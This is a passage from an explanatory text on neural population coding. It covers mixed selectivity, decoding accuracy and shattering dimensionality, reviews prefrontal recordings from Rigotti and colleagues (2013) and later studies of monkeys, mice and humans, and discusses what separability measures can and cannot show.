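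For the additive code, 781,312 is only an upper limit. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that no arrangement of points can exceed Cover's count. Combinations of separate variables form a regular grid full of parallelograms, so they are not in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that such points have fewer separable labellings and that the exact number is harder to find. For example, the eight combinations of three two-valued variables form the corners of a box in an additive code. Cover's formula would allow 128 of the 256 labellings, but only 104 are separable.

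### Dimensionality and shattering dimensionality

The dimensionality of a set of population responses is the number of independent axes needed to locate them. It is 2 for the parallelogram, 3 for the tetrahedron and at most *P* − 1 for *P* conditions. Some authors also count a dimension for the threshold, which makes the maximum *P*.

This definition is nearly useless for raw data. Average firing rates from a limited number of trials always contain some error, which pushes the points off whatever plane they would otherwise lie on. By this definition, almost every recording with enough neurons would have the maximum dimensionality. Researchers therefore usually measure how widely the responses spread along each axis. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axis with the largest variance, then the axis at right angles to it with the largest remaining variance, and so on. In *Interpreting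 neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) report that researchers commonly count the axes needed to account for 80 percent of the variance. Others count only the axes whose variance exceeds an estimate of the noise.

"Dimensionality" also has other meanings. Perich's *Dimensionality* (2026) gives the example of grid cells in rats. A recording of more than 100 cells has more than 100 axes, but the activity mostly occupies about six dimensions, and within those six it stays close to the surface of a doughnut, where two coordinates specify a position. Perich regards all three numbers as valid. For a linear decoder, six is closest to the definition above, because a flat boundary cannot follow a curved surface.

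Shattering dimensionality measures separability directly. The name comes from machine learning, where a decoder "shatters" a set of points if it can separate them under every labelling. Bernardi and colleagues define shattering dimensionality as the accuracy of a linear decoder averaged over all balanced dichotomies, which split the conditions into two equal groups. In their experiment, monkeys held or released a button in response to four pictures, and the correct responses occasionally reversed without warning. Each trial therefore had one of two contexts, one of two correct actions and one of two outcomes (reward or none), which made eight conditions.

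Eight conditions have 35 balanced dichotomies, or ways to split them into two groups of four. Three of these correspond to context, action and reward. Most of the others have no obvious name. In a perfectly additive code, with the conditions at the corners of a box, only 7 of the 35 would be linearly separable. These are the three variables and four kinds of majority vote, such as whether a condition has at least two of context 1, release and reward.

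Bernardi and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex. Just before a new picture could affect the neurons, when the conditions referred to the previous trial, mean decoding accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.75 in all three areas, compared with 0.5 for chance. After the picture appeared, it was 0.88 or 0.89.

Mean accuracy is not the same as the share of dichotomies that are separable, because a linear decoder can classify some conditions correctly even when a dichotomy is not separable. XOR is not linearly separable in an additive code, but a boundary that cuts off one corner of the parallelogram classifies three of the four conditions correctly. Accuracy can therefore reach 75 percent, although many fitting methods would not find this boundary.

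*Effective learning is accompanied by high dimensional and efficient representations* (2017) uses a different definition, which averages over every division of the conditions into two groups, including unbalanced ones. Chance accuracy is far above one half when one condition is separated from seven others, so this average is not directly comparable with one over balanced dichotomies.

*Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) describes a version that uses the logarithm of the number of labellings a decoder can implement, which compresses the differences. For 24 conditions, the maximum base-2 logarithm is 24, and 781,312 labellings give 19.6. A population could therefore score more than 80 percent of the maximum even if a decoder could implement less than 5 percent of the labellings.

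Separability can be high even when nearly all the variance lies in a few dimensions, because decoding depends on how large a difference is compared with the noise in the same direction. Suppose the monkey's four responses differ by 20 spikes per second along one axis depending on the picture, by 20 along a second axis depending on the rule, and by only 2 along a third depending on the correct action. The picture and rule axes contain 99.5 percent of the variance between conditions, so PCA with the usual 80 percent criterion would give a dimensionality of two. But if noise along the third axis has a standard deviation of 0.5, a threshold halfway between "release" and "hold" is two standard deviations from each, and the decoder is right on about 98 percent of trials.

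This mismatch also appears in recordings. Bernardi and colleagues found that dimensionality measured by PCA could be low while shattering dimensionality was high, especially before the picture appeared. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed about 14,000 neurons from 43 areas of the mouse cortex, recorded while mice turned a wheel to move a picture to the centre of a screen. Dimensionality measured by PCA rose from sensory to cognitive areas, but shattering dimensionality was above 90 percent in every area. According to Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute, the 2026 version in *Nature* is titled *Rarely categorical and highly separable*, which describes the high shattering dimensionality more exactly. In people, *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that information about natural scenes extends far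 beyond the few dimensions with the largest variance.

High separability is common but not guaranteed. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that shattering dimensionality fell as monkeys learned a task in which only one variable, the context, mattered. Decoders read the context equally well throughout learning, but became worse at reading which set of stimuli the monkey had seen and the XOR of set and context. Training can therefore change how many variables a linear decoder can read.

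### What "almost any" requires

The counts above apply to labellings of the recorded conditions, so they include a variable only if it differs between those conditions. If the monkey had worked only under the cat rule, the recording would contain no examples of the dog rule, and nobody could fit a decoder to tell the two rules apart. A variable that changes within conditions, such as the monkey's thirst, is decodable only if the neurons respond to it or to something correlated with it. Thirst generally falls over a session as the monkey earns juice. If a neuron's firing rate also drifts over the session for an unrelated reason, a decoder may predict thirst from the drift.

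Correlation between variables also means that one decoder can be described as decoding any of them. An experiment with only the cat and the dog has two conditions, and there is only one way to divide them. If the dog's picture is also darker and larger, the decoder for the animal is also the decoder for brightness and for size. Adding a bright dog and a dark cat would create new dichotomies that separate these possibilities. The design of the experiment therefore limits how many variables a decoder can distinguish, however many neurons the researchers record.

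Experimental conditions may evoke neural responses too similar for the conditions to count separately. Fusi and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a monkey reached for targets in 27 directions. If the responses to each group of three neighbouring directions were practically the same, the experiment would have only about nine distinguishable conditions, and the maximum dimensionality would fall from 27 to about nine.

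The difference between responses must also be large enough relative to the noise. Suppose two conditions differ by only 1 spike per second in each neuron, and each neuron's rate varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 5, independently of the others. The best linear decoder is right 54 percent of the time with one neuron, 84 percent with 100 and 98 percent with 400. Accuracy rises because the distance between the two mean responses grows with the square root of the number of neurons, from 1 to 10 to 20, while the noise along the line between them stays at 5. Large populations can therefore make even weak effects decodable. The improvement levels off if the neurons share fluctuations in the direction that separates the conditions, because adding more neurons does not average those out.

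In practice, the experimenter doesn't know the best weights and needs enough trials to estimate them. With the same 400 neurons, a simple decoder that weights each neuron by the difference between its average rates in the two conditions would be right on about 79 percent of new trials after ten training trials per condition, and about 95 percent after 100. Bernardi and colleagues included only neurons with at least 15 suitable trials in each of the eight conditions, and set aside five of those trials per condition for testing. Fusi and colleagues recommend experiments with many conditions because simple tasks cannot reveal high dimensionality. However, each added condition leaves fewer trials for the others.

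With too few trials, overfitting can also make a flat arrangement look separable. Fusi and colleagues point out that noise may push the corners of a parallelogram out of their plane, so that a decoder separates XOR on the trials used to fit it but not on others. Testing the decoder on held-out trials reveals this error. But if the population responses are affinely independent and the noise is small, a decoder can pass that test for any grouping of the conditions, even a meaningless one. A stricter test has to use conditions that were left out of the fit.

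If two conditions produce exactly the same distribution of population responses, any decoder, linear or not, gives the same distribution of answers for both. So if a decoder is reliably more accurate than chance on properly held-out trials, that is good evidence that the responses contain information about the variable or about something correlated with it.

*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) explains that accuracy at chance shows only that the chosen decoder could not extract the information, not that the population lacks it. The additive code for the cat and the dog is an extreme example. One linear decoder can read the picture from it and another can read the rule, and together the picture and the rule determine whether the monkey should hold on. Yet no single weighted sum and threshold can recover the correct action.

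## The 2013 prefrontal recordings that made the case

In 2013, Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi, Earl Miller and four colleagues published the best-known test of whether prefrontal neurons add up task variables or mix them nonlinearly and in varied ways. They reanalysed recordings of prefrontal neurons in two monkeys that had to remember pairs of pictures. They concluded that neuroscientists should pay less attention to cells that are easy to interpret and more to the mixed cells that most analyses had passed over.

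### Two pictures and two ways to report them

Warden (2006), in *Multi-item Memory in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, made the recordings to study how the brain holds two items in memory at once. Each item might have its own group of cells, or the same cells might carry both. The results favoured shared cells. During the delay, the activity of most neurons depended on both remembered pictures, and a neuron's response to a pair was only partly predictable from its responses to single pictures.

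In later experiments, the monkeys reported their memory in two different ways. *Task-Dependent Changes in Short-Term Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex* (Warden and Miller, 2010) describes the version that Rigotti's team used. On each trial, the monkey grasped a bar and saw two different pictures, each followed by a delay. In the recognition task, it then released the bar when a second sequence matched the first. In the recall task, three pictures appeared together, and it looked at the two it remembered in order. The tasks alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. Lindsay and colleagues later compared their random network with the same recordings that Rigotti's team used.

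Both tasks required the same memory, but the neurons encoded the first picture more strongly than the second in the recall task, and the second more strongly than the first in the recognition task. Most of the neurons carried information about both the task and the pictures.

The experiment had 24 conditions, from four possible first pictures, three remaining choices for the second and two tasks. Rigotti's team analysed 237 neurons from area 46, on the side of the prefrontal cortex. One responded to picture C when it came first, more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded to pictures A and D when they came second, but only in the recall task and only after picture C.

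### Removing each neuron's average preference

The team first trained decoders to identify the task, the first picture and the second picture. Peak accuracy was close to 100 percent for all three. Neurons that simply fire more in one task or for one picture could account for all of this accuracy, so the team removed these preferences and repeated the decoding.

The team says a neuron has classical selectivity for the task if its average rate over the 12 recall conditions differs from its average over the 12 recognition conditions. To remove this selectivity, they added random activity that made the two averages equal but preserved the differences between individual conditions within each task. For example, the invented nonlinear neuron from the cat and dog experiment fires at 10 spikes per second for the cat and 18 for the dog under the cat rule, and at 14 and 10 under the dog rule, so its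 averages are 14 and 12. Adding noise with a mean of 2 spikes per second to every trial under the dog rule changes its rates there to 16 and 12. Both averages are now 14, so comparing them would reveal no preference for either rule. But showing the dog instead of the cat still raises the rate by 8 spikes per second under the cat rule and lowers it by 4 under the dog rule.

After the team removed every neuron's classical selectivity for the task, a decoder could still read the task from the population. Accuracy was at chance early in the trial, then rose towards the level of the unaltered population as the monkey saw more pictures. It also rose with the number of neurons. The team got similar results when they removed selectivity for either picture.

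Decoding accuracy for the task rose during the trial because of the geometry of the population responses. Once every neuron has the same average response in both tasks, the two groups of population responses have the same centre, so no flat boundary can separate them completely, just as none can separate XOR in an additive code. But if the responses are otherwise independent, a linear decoder can still classify all but one of the conditions.

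Before the first picture there are two conditions, one for each task, so making their averages equal leaves nothing to decode. In the delay after the first picture there are eight conditions, and the decoder can get at most seven right, or 87.5 percent. In the delay after the second picture there are 24, and the limit rises to 23, or 96 percent. A purely additive population would stay at chance in all three periods, because removing its average preference for the task removes all its information about the task. The rise in decoding accuracy is therefore good evidence of nonlinear mixing that differs between neurons.

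Adding noise is a rather artificial way to alter data, so the team also subtracted the additive part of each neuron's response and got similar results. A researcher who counts only the neurons with a significant average preference can therefore miss information that a decoder could read from the population. The analysis doesn't show that the monkey's brain relies on this information, since the real neurons also had ordinary preferences, which any cell receiving their signals could have used instead.

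### Counting the labellings

In the second analysis, the team estimated how many of the 2²⁴ possible labellings of the conditions a linear decoder could produce. For each labelling, the decoder had to give the same answer on every trial of a condition, and the team tested it on trials not used to fit it. They called the number of successful labellings *N*c.

*N*c grew with the number of neurons and levelled off near its maximum, which was 2⁸ = 256 for the eight conditions of the first delay and 2²⁴ for the 24 conditions of the second. The team also simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same amount of noise as the real ones. In the second delay, these allowed several orders of magnitude fewer labellings. The team converted the counts into dimensions with the formula *d* = log₂*N*c, which gave 24 for the prefrontal population and fewer than 8 for the simulated one. They concluded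 that a single readout neuron could perform any two-choice task based on these 24 conditions.

Twenty-four specialised cells that each fired in a different condition could also reach the maximum, without this varied mixing. The team ruled out that explanation by showing that the typical neuron was active in many conditions and that the most selective cells contributed little to the count.

A more serious difficulty is that the count reached 2²⁴ only in a population larger than the one recorded. The team enlarged the population by relabelling the pictures to make new neurons from real ones. For example, a neuron's responses to A, B, C and D became a new neuron's responses to B, D, A and C. Four pictures can be ordered in 24 ways, so each real neuron could stand for up to 24 neurons. This is reasonable if the pictures are interchangeable, because a larger sample of cortex should then contain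 cells with the same pattern of responses but to different pictures.

Relabelling can create diversity, but not nonlinear mixing, because an additive neuron stays additive whatever the pictures are called. For example, if every nonlinear neuron in the area fired only for picture C in first place during the recognition task, together these neurons would add one axis to an additive code. Their relabelled versions would each fire for A, B, C or D, and together would add three axes. The team reported a check that their method had not introduced artificial dimensions, which reduces this concern, but the figure of 2²⁴ is still an extrapolation from 237 cells.

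Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a similar count in *From sensory to perceptual manifolds*, using only recorded neurons. Two monkeys judged which way an illusory edge was tilted in a display of moving dots. The display had three features with two values each, and changing any one of them reversed the tilt, so no linear decoder could read the tilt from an additive code for the features. The researchers used 93 neurons from V2, an early visual area, and counted a labelling as successful if decoding accuracy reached 75 percent. With more than 81 neurons, all 256 labellings of the eight displays succeeded. Simulated neurons with pure selectivity reached only 104, the maximum for an additive code of three two-valued variables.

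The match with theory supports the counting method, and the result shows that a real population can reach the maximum dimensionality without relabelled neurons. It is weaker evidence for the prefrontal figure, because eight conditions need only a third as many dimensions as 24. The result also suggests that the ability to read out every labelling is not limited to areas that support planning.

### From a count to a number of dimensions

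The formula *d* = log₂*N*c does not give the true dimensionality in general. In the simulation by Ma and colleagues, for example, the eight population responses of an additive code lie in three dimensions, or four with the threshold included, but the formula gives 6.7 for their 104 labellings. Rigotti's team stated the formula for a sufficiently large number of inputs, but adding neurons doesn't solve the problem, because the count for pure neurons stayed at 104 however many Ma and colleagues added.

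If the responses span *N* dimensions, counting the threshold as one, a linear decoder can produce at least 2^*N* labellings of the conditions, and usually many more. Some set of *N* conditions has affinely independent responses, so the decoder can produce all 2^*N* labellings of that set. Each of these boundaries also assigns the remaining conditions to one side or the other, which gives at least 2^*N* different labellings of all the conditions. The base-2 logarithm of the count is therefore at least *N*. It equals *N* when every labelling is separable, which requires all the responses to be affinely independent. Any dependence between them makes at least one labelling impossible, as when four responses form a parallelogram and the decoder can't produce the XOR labelling.

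If *N*c were exactly 2²⁴, the prefrontal responses would have the maximum dimensionality. But *N*c was an estimate, and its logarithm hardly changes near the maximum. By Cover's count, responses with only 16 of the 24 dimensions could allow 95 percent of the labellings, which would give *d* = 23.9. The estimate of *N*c would have to be accurate to within a few percent to distinguish 16 dimensions from 24. The claim that a linear readout could perform nearly any two-choice task on these conditions is therefore safer than the claim that the responses fill all 24 dimensions.

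The value of *d* for the simulated pure neurons is odd in the opposite direction, because it is lower than expected. Pure neurons can provide eight dimensions in this experiment, including the threshold. Without noise, a large enough population of them should therefore produce at least 256 labellings, and *d* should be at least 8. The reported value was lower, so it must partly reflect noise or the estimation procedure. This hardly weakens the comparison with the real neurons, which had the same level of noise, but it does mean that neither value of *d* should be treated as an exact number of axes.

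The method also needs a lot of data. According to *Effective learning is accompanied by high dimensional and efficient representations*, the prefrontal study needed about 4,000 data points, more than typical experiments provide without resampling. That paper therefore averages decoding accuracy over labellings instead of counting successes.

The 237 neurons were not all recorded together, so the team had to combine separate recordings into pseudo-trials. Pseudo-trials don't preserve the correlations between neurons, but the team found that this had no appreciable effect on decoding accuracy.

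### What changed when the monkeys made mistakes

In the third analysis, the team tested whether dimensionality fell on error trials. They used only the recall task, which had 12 conditions, because the monkeys made too few errors in the recognition task. They measured activity in the 121 neurons that had enough error trials, in the middle of the second delay, before the three pictures appeared.

The estimated dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. A small fall on this logarithmic scale can reflect a large loss of dimensions. Reducing the true number of dimensions from 12 to 6 would halve Cover's count, which would lower its logarithm only from 12 to 11.

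The team then split each neuron's responses into an additive part and a nonlinear remainder. Dimensionality was still significantly higher on correct trials than on errors after they subtracted the additive part, but the difference was negligible after they subtracted the nonlinear part. The drop in dimensionality on error trials therefore came from weaker interactions between variables, and a separate analysis based on PCA gave the same result.

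But the monkeys' mistakes had no such effect on decoding the pictures. The team fitted decoders for the first and second pictures on correct trials, then tested them on other correct trials and on errors. Just before the monkeys responded, accuracy was nearly perfect and practically the same on correct and error trials. The team also checked that this was not just a ceiling effect, in which accuracy is too high for a real difference to show.

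A researcher who looked only at decoding accuracy for the pictures could not have told that these were error trials. In Fuster's early work, by contrast, the memory cells' sustained firing was missing on error trials.

The monkeys probably did use the information, since they could hardly have succeeded at recall without remembering the pictures. But they also had to turn the memory into two eye movements in the right order, towards pictures whose positions they had only just seen. The team proposes that the additive part of the responses survived on error trials, which was enough to decode each picture separately, but that the nonlinear part, which lets a readout neuron respond to combinations, was disrupted. Whether or not this is correct, decoding accuracy measured how much information was present and did not predict whether the monkey would act on it successfully.

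Decoding accuracy does track success in some experiments. In *Effective learning is accompanied by high dimensional and efficient representations*, people learned the monetary values of 12 unfamiliar shapes over four days, and brain scans recorded their responses to the shapes. Among 19 participants, those who had learned more by the end of the first day had higher average separability on the last day, with a correlation of 0.56. The accuracy of a decoder that identified individual shapes correlated with learning almost as strongly, at 0.55. This study compared people instead of trials and measured blood oxygen instead of spikes, so it doesn't contradict the result in monkeys. It suggests that whether decoding accuracy tracks performance depends on the task and on what the researchers compare.

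Several controls support the link between dimensionality and errors. For the 121 neurons, the numbers of correct and error trials differed by less than 4 percent, so the fall in dimensionality on error trials was not simply a result of having less data. Differences in average firing rate, in the variability of single neurons and in the overall level of activity across the population didn't explain it either. The team also measured the fall before the monkey responded, so the wrong eye movement cannot have caused it.

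The link is still a correlation. A lapse in the monkey's attention might have weakened the interactions and separately caused the mistake. The team speculates along similar lines that prefrontal neurons mix the task variables with other influences that the experimenter doesn't control, and that too much variation in these influences disturbs the nonlinear responses first. They describe nonlinear mixed selectivity as "most useful but also most fragile". On this account, its weakening might cause the error or might just be a sensitive sign that the animal is distracted. To decide between these, an experimenter would have to disturb the interactions while leaving the additive responses alone, which would be very hard to do.

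The pseudo-trials limit the conclusion further. Dimensionality is a property of responses across a set of conditions, so nobody can measure it on one trial, and the team had to combine error trials from neurons recorded at different times. The same pseudo-trial could include a trial on which the monkey confused the order of the pictures and another on which it was barely paying attention. The analysis therefore shows that error trials differed from correct ones as a group, but not that dimensionality fell before each mistake.

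Later recordings provide less support for the link between nonlinear mixing and correct performance. Dang and colleagues found no weakening of nonlinear mixing on error trials, but their neurons showed little of it to begin with, which left little room for a decrease.

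## Variables that can be decoded though the task does not need them

The monkeys in the 2013 analysis had to remember two pictures and which task they were doing, so it is not surprising that decoders could read all three. Rigotti's team also estimated that a linear decoder could produce nearly all of the 16.8 million labellings of the 24 conditions, almost none of which the monkeys needed. For example, neither task required a monkey to group "A then B, recall" with "D then C, recognition" and separate them from the other 22 conditions.

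A variable can be unnecessary to a task in several ways. The colour of a display does not help a monkey judge its motion, but becomes useful when the task switches to colour. The width of a shape may change from trial to trial without ever affecting the reward. Some dichotomies, like the one above, are groupings that nobody has named.

A decoder can succeed for different reasons in these cases. An animal that will soon have to judge colour again has a reason to keep track of it. The animal has no such reason to track the width, but it still sees the width and may take weeks to learn that it doesn't matter. Neither explanation works for an unnamed grouping, because nothing in the animal's training could have favoured it. If a decoder can read such a grouping, the cause must be the general arrangement of the population responses.

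### Motion on colour trials

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) showed two macaques a patch of moving red and green dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and the monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. The strength of both signals varied at random, so the motion could favour one target while the colour favoured the other. Over about 287,000 trials, the monkeys' choices depended strongly on the feature they had to judge and only weakly on the other.

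One possible explanation was that attention suppresses the unneeded feature in the visual areas, before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. If so, prefrontal activity should carry little information about motion while the monkey judges colour. The researchers tested this in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements. They pooled 388 single neurons with 1,014 multi-units, each combining spikes from several cells that they could not separate.

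The researchers used PCA to reduce the population responses to 12 dimensions, which removed much of the noise. Regression then gave each unit a separate coefficient for motion, colour, context and the monkey's choice, and the coefficients of all the units for one variable defined that variable's axis. To measure how strongly the population represented motion at a given moment, they took a weighted sum of its activity along the motion axis, as a linear decoder does before applying a threshold.

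They found no evidence that the unneeded feature was filtered out before it reached the prefrontal cortex. The measurements were reliable, since average responses from one half of the trials accounted for 94 percent of the variance in the other half. In one monkey, however, the coefficients for colour and choice were so strongly correlated that the researchers could not separate the two variables, so the evidence that colour could be decoded separately from choice comes mainly from the other monkey. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, used a new method to find the axes and also concluded that the prefrontal cortex carries both relevant and irrelevant sensory information.

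To explain how the monkeys could ignore a signal that had already reached the prefrontal cortex, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network, whose units feed activity back to one another, on the same task. The network received both signals in both contexts but accumulated only the one needed in that context into a decision. The other signal disturbed the network's activity briefly and had no effect on its choices. A variable can therefore enter a decision-making circuit without affecting the decision.

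The feature the monkeys were supposed to ignore influenced their choices a little, more than it influenced the network's. Attention may also weaken the unneeded signal before it reaches the prefrontal cortex, though not enough to remove it. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, found that two models fitted prefrontal responses equally well. In one model the prefrontal cortex processed its inputs differently in each context, while in the other the inputs themselves changed slightly between contexts.

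### A width that never mattered

Both features in the dot task were relevant at different times, so the task can't show what happens to a feature that is never relevant. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, published by Michał Wójcik and colleagues in June 2026, provides evidence on this. Most prefrontal recordings come from animals that already know their task, but Wójcik's team recorded from two macaques starting on the first day they saw theirs.

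On each trial, a monkey saw a blue or green circle, followed by a square or a diamond. Under an XOR rule, it received a reward after blue and square or green and diamond, but not after the other two combinations. The shape was also either narrow or broad, but its width did not predict the reward. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze on the centre of the screen. As they learned the rule, they increasingly ended unrewarded trials early by looking away, but did so less often on rewarded trials.

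The team recorded 376 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex and divided each monkey's sessions into four learning stages. For each stage, they pooled the neurons from both monkeys, fitted linear decoders on half the trials and tested them on the other half.

In the first stage, decoders could read the colour, the shape, their XOR and even the width. By the fourth stage, accuracy had fallen for colour, shape and width, but not for the XOR. Mean accuracy over the 35 balanced dichotomies of the eight conditions also fell. The first principal component's share of the variance between conditions rose from 47 to 58 percent.

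The probability that chance alone would produce a fall at least as large was below 0.001 for shape, about 0.01 for the mean over the 35 dichotomies, and about 0.03 for both colour and width. These tests were one-sided, so only a fall counted as evidence. That is defensible because the team had predicted a fall, but two-sided tests would roughly double the values and put colour and width just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

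A fall in accuracy also doesn't mean that the information disappeared. Each stage had only 94 neurons on average, and with a larger sample a decoder might still have read the width in the fourth stage.

### Less variety, not less mixing

Wójcik's team also used regression to measure each neuron's selectivity for colour, shape and the XOR, and compared the neurons in each stage with two models. In the random model, the three selectivities vary independently of one another across neurons, with equal variance. In the minimal model, neurons respond only to the XOR. Neurons in the first stage were statistically indistinguishable from the random model, but by the fourth stage selectivity had shifted significantly towards the minimal model.

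A neuron that responds only to the XOR still has nonlinear mixed selectivity for colour and shape, like the invented neuron that fired whenever the monkey should release the bar. So the neurons could change in this way while still mixing the variables. They became more alike in how they mixed them, which reduces the number of axes.

This also affects how to interpret the average over the 35 dichotomies. Suppose a population carried only the XOR of colour and shape, without any noise. A decoder would classify the XOR with 100 percent accuracy. Sixteen other dichotomies match the XOR in six of the eight conditions when their labels are the right way round, so the decoder would get 75 percent for those. The remaining 18 are unrelated to the XOR and would stay at 50 percent. The average would be about 63 percent even though the population carried just one variable, so an average somewhat above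 chance is poor evidence that a population carries many variables.

Saving energy is one reason learning might reduce variety. The team trained artificial networks to predict the reward, with or without a penalty for high firing rates. Without the penalty, the units remained randomly mixed, but with a strong penalty they became selective only for the XOR. The simulations show that penalizing high firing rates can remove signals a network doesn't need. They don't show how a brain learns to compute the XOR, because the team supplied it to the networks as an input.

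There are other possible explanations for the monkeys' results. The electrodes were moved forward by at least 62.5 micrometres before every session to pick up new cells. In one monkey, this added up to at least a millimetre over the first experiment, so the later recordings came from deeper tissue, and the animal was also better trained by then. And because the XOR predicted the reward, a decoder for it might have been detecting the monkey's expectation of a reward or its preparation to receive one.

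To address the problem with reward, the team reanalysed recordings from four other monkeys that had learned to report whether two shapes matched. "Match" has the same logical form as XOR, but these monkeys earned a reward for every correct answer, whether or not the shapes matched. The neurons' activity again became closer to the minimal model after training, so reward expectation is less likely to explain the whole effect.

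### New colours under the same rule

In a second experiment, the same two monkeys saw two new colours, pink and khaki, mixed in with blue and green. One new colour signalled the same rule as blue, and the other signalled the same rule as green. The team calls the signalled rule the context. They recorded 356 neurons and analysed the half-second after the colour appeared. The monkey had not yet seen the shape and could not predict the reward, so reward expectation could not explain the results.

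Four colours can be divided into two pairs in three ways. Suppose that pink follows the same rule as blue, and khaki the same rule as green. One division is then by context, with blue and pink against green and khaki, and another is by familiarity, with blue and green against pink and khaki. The third, the XOR of context and familiarity, puts blue with khaki and green with pink. This division has no everyday name, and the monkey did not need it for the task.

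Of these three divisions, only context was decoded with steady accuracy over the four learning stages. Accuracy fell most clearly for familiarity (p < 0.001), and it also fell for the unnamed division (p ≈ 0.02). Accuracy for width, which had already dropped in the first experiment, fell further.

When the new colours first appeared, many neurons distinguished mainly between old and new, which the researchers interpret as a response to novelty. In the second stage, the neurons were again indistinguishable from the random model, and in the third and fourth they moved towards a minimal model in which only context matters. Greater electrode depth would not easily explain why random mixing returned after the new colours appeared and then declined.

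Rigotti's monkeys were also well trained, yet a decoder could read nearly every labelling from their prefrontal responses. Wójcik's team suggests that the difference may come from how the animals were trained. Their monkeys were given the whole task on the first day, and the width was irrelevant throughout. In many other experiments, animals learn a task in parts or switch between tasks in blocks, so information that is useless now may become useful later. This would also explain why motion could still be decoded on colour trials.

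The explanation is plausible, but the team proposed it after seeing the results. Testing it properly would require training similar animals on the same stimuli under both schedules. The tasks also differ in other ways. Rigotti's monkeys needed both pictures in both of their tasks, so no feature of the pictures was comparable to the width.

*Task structure tailors the geometry of neural representations* reports that many ways of splitting the task conditions into two groups could be decoded from activity in the human lateral prefrontal cortex with above-chance accuracy, but that task-relevant features were decoded significantly more accurately than irrelevant ones.

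### Arbitrary groupings across the mouse cortex

The broadest evidence on unnamed groupings of conditions comes from a 2024 preprint by Posani and colleagues, which covers 43 regions of the mouse cortex recorded while mice turned a wheel to earn water. The researchers defined 16 conditions using four variables with two values each: the side of the screen where a picture appeared, its contrast, the side where pictures had been more common in that block of trials, and whether the mouse was moving its whiskers. Whisking had no effect on the reward.

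Not every region responded differently to all 16 conditions, so the researchers fitted a decoder to each pair, merged the conditions it could not distinguish, and repeated this until it could distinguish every remaining pair. The number of conditions left ranged from 5 in the part of the touch cortex that serves the nose to 16 in the secondary motor cortex.

The researchers then generated random dichotomies of these remaining conditions and counted how many a linear decoder could read. One dichotomy might put left-side pictures during whisking and faint right-side pictures in one group, and all the other conditions in the second. The share of dichotomies the decoder could read is their measure of shattering dimensionality, and it was about 90 percent or more in almost every region they plotted.

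The merging step limits what this result shows. The nose region distinguishes only five groups of conditions, so a decoder could produce at most 2⁵ = 32 labellings of the original 16 conditions. The secondary motor cortex distinguishes all 16, which allows up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536. Both regions can still score near the maximum, because the score covers only the distinctions each region already makes.

The preprint also set a lenient threshold, counting a dichotomy as readable if accuracy reached 65 percent. In a noise-free additive code for three two-valued variables, only 7 of the 35 balanced dichotomies are linearly separable, but an ordinary linear decoder would reach at least 75 percent accuracy on 31 of them, giving the code a score of 89 percent by this criterion. This is because most dichotomies overlap considerably with one of the three variables or a sum of them. Noise would lower the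 score, and real recordings differ from this example in other ways. Still, a high score with this threshold is not enough to rule out an additive code, although the calculation doesn't show that the mouse cortex uses one.

The *Nature* version dropped "always high-dimensional" from the study's title. Posani (2026) uses the new wording in a talk summary, *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy*, but doesn't explain the change.

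One reason may be that, in the results, "always" held for shattering dimensionality but not for dimensionality measured by PCA, which was lower in primary sensory areas. According to the summary of a later version of the preprint, the code was high-dimensional "in all but the lower levels of the cortical hierarchy", though the title still contained "always". The talk summary adds that separability is maximal only after accounting for the information that each area encodes.

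### Are there specialist neurons?

Posani and colleagues tested whether neurons fall into a few groups of identical specialists, because such a population could have no more dimensions than it has groups. They described each neuron by how strongly it responded to eight variables, including the picture, the mouse's choice, the reward, licking and whisking, and then used a standard algorithm to sort the neurons into clusters.

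A clustering algorithm returns clusters even when the data have none, so the researchers also ran it on artificial neurons drawn from a single continuous distribution with the same average responses and correlations as the real ones. Of the regions with enough neurons to test, only three had significantly clearer clusters than the artificial data: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the part of the primary touch cortex that serves the upper limb. Even in these regions, the clusters were not well separated.

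In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Fusi, a senior author of the study, says that specialised neurons exist but are "the exceptions". The researchers could predict surprisingly well from a neuron's responses which large module of the cortex it came from. Regions therefore differ in what their neurons respond to, even if the neurons within a region don't form neat groups.

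Other researchers have found neurons in the frontal cortex that specialize in single variables. Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, in rats that made decisions based on both perception and value. They clustered the neurons without making assumptions about the variables and found distinct groups. Each group's responses matched one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence in the decision. Neurons that they identified as sending signals to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps to select actions, persistently carried one variable, the combined value of an option.

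These findings are hard to attribute to arbitrary labels, because the groups emerged before the researchers matched them to variables, and one group of cells had a known anatomical target. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports that a 2021 study supported the finding. In the same article, Liam Paninski, the mouse study's other senior author, objects that studies of specialist cells typically use a single electrode, which can miss quieter cells with broader responses.

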